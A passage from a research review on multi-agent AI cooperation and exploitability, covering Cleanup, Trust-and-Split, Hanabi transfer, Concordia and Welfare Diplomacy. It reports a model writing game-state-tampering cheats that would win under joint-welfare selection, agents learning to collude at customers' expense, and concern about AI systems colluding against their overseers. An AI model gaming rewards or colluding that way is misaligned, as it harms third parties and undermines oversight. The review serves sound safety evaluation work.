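The extra feedback helped mainly in Cleanup. In one of the better programs written with it, up to seven of the ten agents cleaned when the river was badly polluted. In a program written from reward alone, only four specific agents could ever clean. The evidence is limited because each figure averages only three independent runs, and the ranges for Gemini in Cleanup overlap (1.16 to 2.57 versus 1.44 to 3.49).

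These results concern joint welfare among copies. Every agent runs the same code, so a program that raises the average reward also raises the total, and no agent can gain by defecting on the others. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which builds on this method, also treats such cooperation as joint optimization, whose solution need not be an equilibrium among self-interested players. Results with copies probably overstate how much agents would cooperate with different models. In Affonso's tests, most models cooperated with other models about as much as with copies of themselves, or less.

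Gallego also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for programs that cheat, and it wrote five that tamper with the state of the game. In Cleanup, one agent ran a cheating program alongside nine honest agents. An agent that teleported onto apples collected 34 points, up from 17, when its partners never cleaned. When its partners ran a cooperative program, it collected 1,000, up from 104, because it benefited from their cleaning. Disabling the cooperative partners gained the cheater nothing, because the river then filled with waste.

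Cooperative partners were therefore much more profitable to exploit, but only for an agent that could break the game's rules. Another cheat, which created apples at will, raised total efficiency to 5.99, more than any legitimate program achieved, so a developer who selected programs by joint welfare alone would have preferred it.

### Does training on zero-sum games carry over?

Developers may train models on zero-sum games for reasons unrelated to negotiation, such as improving their reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Even in the negotiation game, one side's reward was always the negative of the other's, so the training did not reward deals that made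 both sides better off. If models learn to disregard such deals in other settings too, this training could make them harder to exploit and less cooperative.

No published study appears to have tested this in a social dilemma. The nearest evidence is from *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on tic-tac-toe, simple poker and a small version of Hanabi, a game in which players share one score and help each other with hints. It scored the agents on that version of Hanabi and a harder one, with 100 as the best possible score.

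| Games used in training | Small Hanabi | Harder Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 50.5 | 29.8 |
| Poker | 45.0 | 29.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe and poker | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| Hanabi | 55.6 | 33.9 |
| All three | 54.3 | 36.8 |

The results are mixed. An agent trained only on tic-tac-toe did almost as well at Hanabi as one trained on Hanabi itself, and its score in the small version of Hanabi rose during training. The agent trained on both competitive games did about half as well. Yuan and colleagues attribute its low score to the lack of cooperative training, but the agents trained on a single competitive game lacked it too.

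The agents also solved mathematics and science problems together. The agent trained only on competitive games averaged 80.3%, compared with 79.1% for the untrained model and 82.2% for the agent trained on all three. Training only on competitive games therefore didn't make the agent worse at working with a partner. But in these tasks, as in Hanabi, the partners want the same thing, so the scores measure how well an agent coordinates, not whether it would pass up a chance to gain at its partner's expense.

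In an experiment that bears more directly on hardening, Yuan and colleagues trained some agents against a strong fixed opponent instead of copies of themselves. The poker agent kept most of its poker score when moving first (76.2 against 79.0), but scored 0 in every other game, including tic-tac-toe and both versions of Hanabi, so the training seems to have damaged its general ability to play. The tic-tac-toe agent became better at its own game against the fixed opponent, but scored 34.9 instead of 50.5 in small Hanabi.

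The negotiation game in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) would suit the missing test. It can reward players for cooperating, competing or a mixture of the two, with everything else unchanged. Liao, Tomlin and Klein trained models through self-play under each objective, and these scored 2.5 to 6 times as high as the originals when playing with people. A researcher could take the models trained to compete, have them play the cooperative and mixed versions, and compare them with the originals.

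## Choosing what to train and test for

A developer who trains an agent to deal with others has to decide how to measure its performance. Three possible measures are worst-case loss (how badly the agent does against its most damaging partner), joint welfare and cooperative robustness. Even in one small game, the best agent can depend on which measure is used.

### One game, three winners

Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in Trust-and-Split, a game where two players talk and then divide ten coins. Cooperators were trained on the sum of both players' points, defectors were trained on their own points, and Advantage Alignment agents mostly reciprocate. The table gives each agent's average points per round with each kind of partner. The last three columns are calculated from those figures and weight the three partners equally.

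| Agent | With cooperators | With defectors | With Advantage Alignment agents | Worst case | Mean joint welfare | Mean own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 | 17.5 | 83.3 | 34.8 |
| Defector | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 59.8 | 36.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 73.8 | 37.6 |

When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 17.5 and the defector 50.6, so their joint welfare is 68.1. Defectors have the highest worst-case payoff, cooperators the highest joint welfare, and Advantage Alignment agents the highest average payoff for themselves.

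The last of these leads, 1.5 points in mean own payoff, is the least certain and could easily be chance. Each figure is an average over eight training runs, and the Advantage Alignment runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points with copies and 6.3 with cooperators. Two of the eight runs ended in persistent defection. If those two earned exactly 27.5 with copies, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50, so a developer who could identify and discard failed runs would have a much better agent than the table suggests.

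The "worst case" in the table covers only three partners. An agent that always asks for all ten coins is guaranteed an average of 27.5 points, because it gets at least five coins whatever its partner asks for, and a coin is worth 5.5 points to it on average. This is also the security value, the most any agent can guarantee itself, because a partner that asks for everything can hold any agent to 27.5. The true worst case could be lower than the other two figures, which are 17.5 for cooperators and 26.2 for Advantage Alignment agents. Piche and colleagues trained an opponent against the Advantage Alignment agents, but they rewarded it for its own points, not for lowering the agents' scores.

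### Worst-case loss

Average payoffs are calculated for a fixed mix of partners, but exploiters choose whom to deal with. If a company runs many copies of one agent, anyone who finds a weakness can use it against all of them. The lie about rock-paper-scissors that fooled GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, would probably work on any copy with the same settings. Cooperators could also become known as easy targets. If 80% of their partners were defectors and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, their average payoff would fall from 34.8 to 22.7, less than they could guarantee themselves by asking for every coin. A worst-case score would have revealed this risk because it doesn't depend on the mix of partners.

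An agent's worst-case partner may be one that nobody would build. If two agents haggle over a bag of rice and both get nothing without a deal, a partner that rejects every offer leaves any agent with zero. A skilled negotiator therefore has the same worst-case score as an agent that never agrees to anything.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, ran into a problem they call self-sabotage when they trained adversaries to find flaws in game-playing networks. In their example, the adversary has an action that gives both players −1 whatever the agent does. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's score always picks that action, and the agent learns nothing because no reply helps.

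Their remedy is to allow only rational adversaries. An adversary is rational if its strategy is a best response to at least one strategy its partner might play. In the example, the adversary must then choose between its two useful actions, each of which earns a reward only if the agent plays the matching action. The agent can guarantee an average reward of 0.5 against any rational partner by playing its own two actions equally often.

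To train such adversaries, Lauffer and colleagues give each one a practice partner, called a manipulator, in a separate copy of the game. The adversary learns only to maximize its own reward with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to steer the adversary towards strategies that happen to go badly for the agent.

They tested this in a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same color without seeing each other's position. An ordinary adversary reduced every agent's score to 0 by collecting no coins, but scores against rational adversaries differed between agents. An agent trained by self-play scored 0.98 with its copy but only 0.16 against one rational attack, while an agent trained to withstand such attacks scored 0.84.

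In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook in a shared kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent relied on both players moving around the kitchen clockwise, and the adversary moved counterclockwise.

A worst-case score can make an agent look more robust than it is if the search for its worst partners is weak. In the coin game, the same self-play agent still scored 0.96 under a second rational attack, which directly minimized its score. The more effective attack looked for partners with whom another agent did well and this one did not. A developer who had tried only the weaker attack would have called the agent robust.

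Restricting the test to rational adversaries also helps less when interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is a best response to everything, so a constant defector counts as rational and the worst case does not change. Even the buyer who refuses every price counts as rational, because refusing is a best response to a seller who never makes an acceptable offer. To exclude that buyer, the rule would have to require that the buyer's plan remain optimal after any offer the seller might make.

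### Joint welfare

In Trust-and-Split, two defectors miss out on 45 of a possible 100 joint points per round. Worst-case scores leave out this loss, but joint welfare includes it, so joint welfare is a natural target for someone responsible for both sides, such as a marketplace operator or a developer whose customers deal with each other.

The total suits a single principal less well, because it can rise when an agent serves its principal badly. A cooperator and a defector together earn 68.1 points, while an Advantage Alignment agent and a defector earn 56.2. The cooperator's pair earns more because the cooperator accepts 10 points less than it could have guaranteed itself, which gives the defector 23.1 more than it would get from another defector. A firm that sent this agent to negotiate a contract would not consider that result a success. If every firm used cooperators, each would earn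 49.9 instead of 27.5, but no single firm can bring that about by its own choice of agent.

The choice of welfare measure can also change how agents rank. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists several measures, including the sum of all rewards and, after the philosopher John Rawls, the reward of the worst-off agent. On the sum, cooperators lead Advantage Alignment agents by 9.5 points. That lead disappears when agents are scored by the lower payoff in each pairing, averaged over the three partners, which gives 35.0 for Advantage Alignment agents, 34.8 for cooperators and 23.7 for defectors.

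Another problem is that the sum usually covers only the players in the game. In the traveler's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two sellers "cooperate" by both naming a price of 5 instead of undercutting each other down to 2. This raises their joint payoff from 4 to 10, but if customers pay those prices, they lose the 6 points that the sellers gain. Training agents on that score would teach them to collude at customers' expense.

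In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) suggest that future work look for a measurable way to distinguish cooperation from collusion. They also note that it is unclear how to make AI systems better at cooperating without making them better at colluding against the people who oversee them. Counting the payoffs of everyone affected would solve the pricing example, but only if the developer knows who is affected and what they lose.

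### Cooperative robustness

A principal mostly wants to know how the agent will do with the partners it is likely to meet. Testing the agent with unfamiliar partners measures this more directly than either of the other scores, provided the test partners resemble the real ones.

In Trust-and-Split, which agent earns the most depends on the mix of partners in the test. Advantage Alignment agents have the highest mean own payoff when cooperators, defectors and Advantage Alignment agents each make up a third of the partners. If Advantage Alignment agents make up less than about 23%, with the rest split evenly between cooperators and defectors, defectors earn the most. Cooperative robustness concerns partners who don't seek to exploit the agent, which is a reason to remove the defectors from the test. Cooperators then average 43.5 and Advantage Alignment agents 43.3, but the test no longer penalizes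 an agent for being easy to exploit.

#### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested language agents with unfamiliar partners. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which each agent describes what it wants to do and a game master, itself a language model, decides what happens. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it, such as prompts, memory and calculations.

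The five settings were merchants haggling over fruit, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and a reality show whose contestants play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Teams practiced on public scenarios for two months. The organizers then scored the agents on 14 new scenarios, changing the time, place, number of players and background characters.

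Each scenario used one of two modes. In visitor mode, the agent was outnumbered by the organizers' characters and had to fit in with their habits. In resident mode, copies of the agent formed the majority, which tested whether a few outsiders could upset their cooperation. The characters followed patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. Some of the new scenarios offered no real chance to cooperate, which tested whether an agent would notice.

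An agent's score was its own payoff, rescaled so that 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest possible in that scenario. The organizers chose most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. This meant they didn't have to compare one player's payoffs with another's, as they would have if they had scored joint welfare.

The average score was 0.426, and only five submissions clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior. The contest used a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024, which is much weaker than current models, so the contest is now more useful as an example of test design than as a measure of what agents can do.

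The results also changed with the partners. In a final round, the five best submissions and the baseline played each other. The submission that had ranked first on the new scenarios finished last, below the baseline, and the one that had ranked fourth won. Rankings also depended on how results were combined. Under four alternative rules, the eventual winner ranked anywhere from second to thirteenth on the same scenarios.

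Smith and colleagues warn that several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that teams had fitted their agents to those scenarios. Averaging over every kind of partner also hides why an agent did badly, since a score of 0.4 could come from an agent that let others exploit it or from one that trusted nobody.

### Combining the targets

#### Welfare with a limit on losses

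One way to combine the criteria is to choose the agent with the highest joint welfare among those whose worst-case loss stays within a limit. In Trust-and-Split, the loss can be measured as the shortfall from the security value of 27.5. It is 0 for defectors, 1.3 for Advantage Alignment agents and 10 for cooperators. A principal who accepts no loss must choose defectors, one who accepts 2 points can choose Advantage Alignment agents, and only one who accepts at least 10 should choose cooperators.

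Advantage Alignment, the middle option, gives a better trade-off than picking a cooperator or a defector at random before each match. To match its mean joint welfare of 73.8 points, a principal picking at random would have to choose the cooperator 60% of the time, and its shortfall against defectors would be about 6 points instead of 1.3.

But a limit on losses doesn't stop a partner from taking an unfair share. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an agent cooperates as long as its running total stays within 2 points of the 1 point per round it could guarantee. The agent will keep cooperating with a partner who occasionally defects by mistake, because every cooperative round adds 2 points to its margin above the limit. However, a partner who repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects also never pushes the agent to the limit. That partner averages 3.67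 points per round, well above the fair share of 3, while the agent averages 2.

A strict limit can also rule out useful resistance to bullies. LAFF's resistance, for example, keeps its payoff below its security value for as long as a bully holds out.

#### Reporting both scores

A developer can report how much payoff an agent gives up at each level of caution instead of fixing a limit. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this for an agent that doesn't know whether to trust its prediction of the other player's behavior. The paper defines missed opportunity as how far the agent falls short of its best possible payoff when the prediction is right, and risk as the largest such shortfall when the prediction may be wrong.

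Li and colleagues' simplest example is matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which each player shows heads or tails and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Playing at random averages 0 against anyone. An agent that acts on its prediction with probability λ, and otherwise plays at random, has a missed opportunity of at most 1 − λ and a risk of at most 1 + λ. They prove that no strategy does better, so missed opportunity and risk always add up to at least 2. Raising λ increases the agent's average winnings when the prediction is right by the same amount as it increases its average losses when the prediction is wrong.

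The trade-off can be better when interests partly coincide. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, suppose the agent follows its prediction with probability λ and otherwise hunts hare. Its missed opportunity is 1 − λ, and its risk is the larger of 3λ and 1. The risk never falls below 1 because an agent that wrongly expects its partner to hunt hare earns 3 instead of 4. Raising λ from 0 to 1/3 therefore lowers the missed opportunity without raising the risk.

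However, the same change increases the shortfall from the security value by up to a full point, so a pair of scores still needs a stated benchmark.

Mukobi and colleagues scored language models on both welfare and exploitability in their version of the board game Diplomacy. Each of the seven countries earns points every year for the supply centers it holds beyond its number of military units. Everyone does well if all disarm, but a disarmed country is vulnerable to attack. The researchers measured welfare in self-play by multiplying the seven players' scores together, and exploitability by how much more a player earned by switching to an exploiting strategy.

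Measuring only welfare would have made the GPT-4 agents look like a success. They achieved the highest welfare of the models tested, but a single exploiter could take advantage of them. The exploiter behaved like the other players until the others had few units left or three years had passed. It then seized their territory, and near the end it disarmed to collect welfare points. According to Mukobi and colleagues, the agents kept attributing peaceful motives to attackers long after the attacks began.

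The exploitability figures also have limits. The exploiter followed a fixed plan, so a better exploiter might have gained more. Adding a second exploiter lowered the measured exploitability, because the two had to share the conquered territory and the score counted only the less successful one. The figures also come from 2023 models.

#### Whether cooperation is the best response

Another combined test is to ask what a selfish partner would do. Reading down the columns of the Trust-and-Split table gives a rough answer:

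- Facing cooperators, a partner earns 50.6 by defecting and 49.9 by cooperating.
- Facing defectors, it earns 27.5 by defecting and 17.5 by cooperating.
- Facing Advantage Alignment agents, it earns 30.0 by defecting, 37.1 by always cooperating and 41.6 by reciprocating.

Only the Advantage Alignment agents pass the test of giving a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. An agent fails if anyone can exploit it or if it never cooperates. Training an opponent against the frozen agent, as Piche and colleagues did, makes the test stronger because the opponent isn't limited to three ready-made strategies. Even an unconditional cooperator can pass where enforceable contracts are available.

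An agent that bullies its partner can also pass the test. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, if an agent always insists on its preferred concert, which is worth 4 to it and 1 to its partner, the partner's best response is to give in. The test should therefore also record the partner's payoff. It also relies on partners responding to incentives, but Stastny and colleagues argue that a partner trained on a different idea of fairness may hold to it even when yielding would give it a higher payoff.

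### A before-and-after test of hardening

The most direct way to find out how much hardening reduces an agent's cooperativeness is to test the same agent before and after hardening, with partners whose intentions the researchers know and the agent doesn't. The test needs at least four kinds of partner.

| Partner | Behavior | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Tells the truth, reciprocates and accepts an even division | How often they reach a deal, and what each side earns |
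| Mistaken | Behaves like the fair partner but makes an honest error in about one round in ten | How long cooperation takes to resume |
| Differently minded | Holds out for another defensible division | How often they reach a deal, and on whose terms |
| Exploitative | Behaves like the fair partner until lying or defecting pays | The agent's shortfall from a stated benchmark, and the exploiter's profit |

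Each kind should include agents from several developers, and the team doing the hardening shouldn't see them in advance. The researchers should also train a new exploiter against each version of the agent, because a hardened version may only have learned to resist the tactics of earlier exploiters.

Trust-and-Split would suit three of the four partners. The fourth, the differently minded partner, needs a bargaining game such as the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, because Trust-and-Split has an obvious fair division. Some matches should also offer no worthwhile deal, so that walking away is sometimes the right choice.

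A third version of the agent should serve as a control, with the same amount of extra training or a prompt of the same length, but no defensive content. Extra training can damage an agent in ways unrelated to caution, as happened to the poker agent that Yuan and colleagues trained against a fixed opponent.

The test would need about 680 independent matches for each version with each kind of partner to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the deal rate from 90% to 85%. If the hardening involves training, the test also needs several training runs. Two of eight Advantage Alignment runs failed in Trust-and-Split, and at that rate it takes eight runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure.

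Researchers should report results separately for each kind of partner, because how much each result should count depends on where the agent will work. The Trust-and-Split figures can illustrate this if the cooperator stands for the agent before hardening, and the defector and the Advantage Alignment agent stand for versions hardened in two different ways. The comparison is only illustrative, because Piche and colleagues trained all three separately. Each cell gives the change in the agent's points per round, followed by the change in its partner's.

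| Partner | Hardened into a defector | Hardened with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | +0.7, −32.4 | −5.0, −12.8 |
| Advantage Alignment agent | −7.1, −18.7 | +4.5, −3.3 |
| Defector | +10.0, −23.1 | +8.7, −20.6 |

The two ways of hardening protect the agent almost equally well against defectors, and they differ mainly in how they affect everyone else. With cooperators, the agent that became a defector gains less than a point while its partner loses 32. A developer who recorded only the agent's own payoff would miss the partner's loss. With Advantage Alignment partners, the agent that became a defector loses 7.1 points. If it met only those partners and defectors, becoming a defector would benefit its principal only if more than about 42% of the agents it met were defectors.
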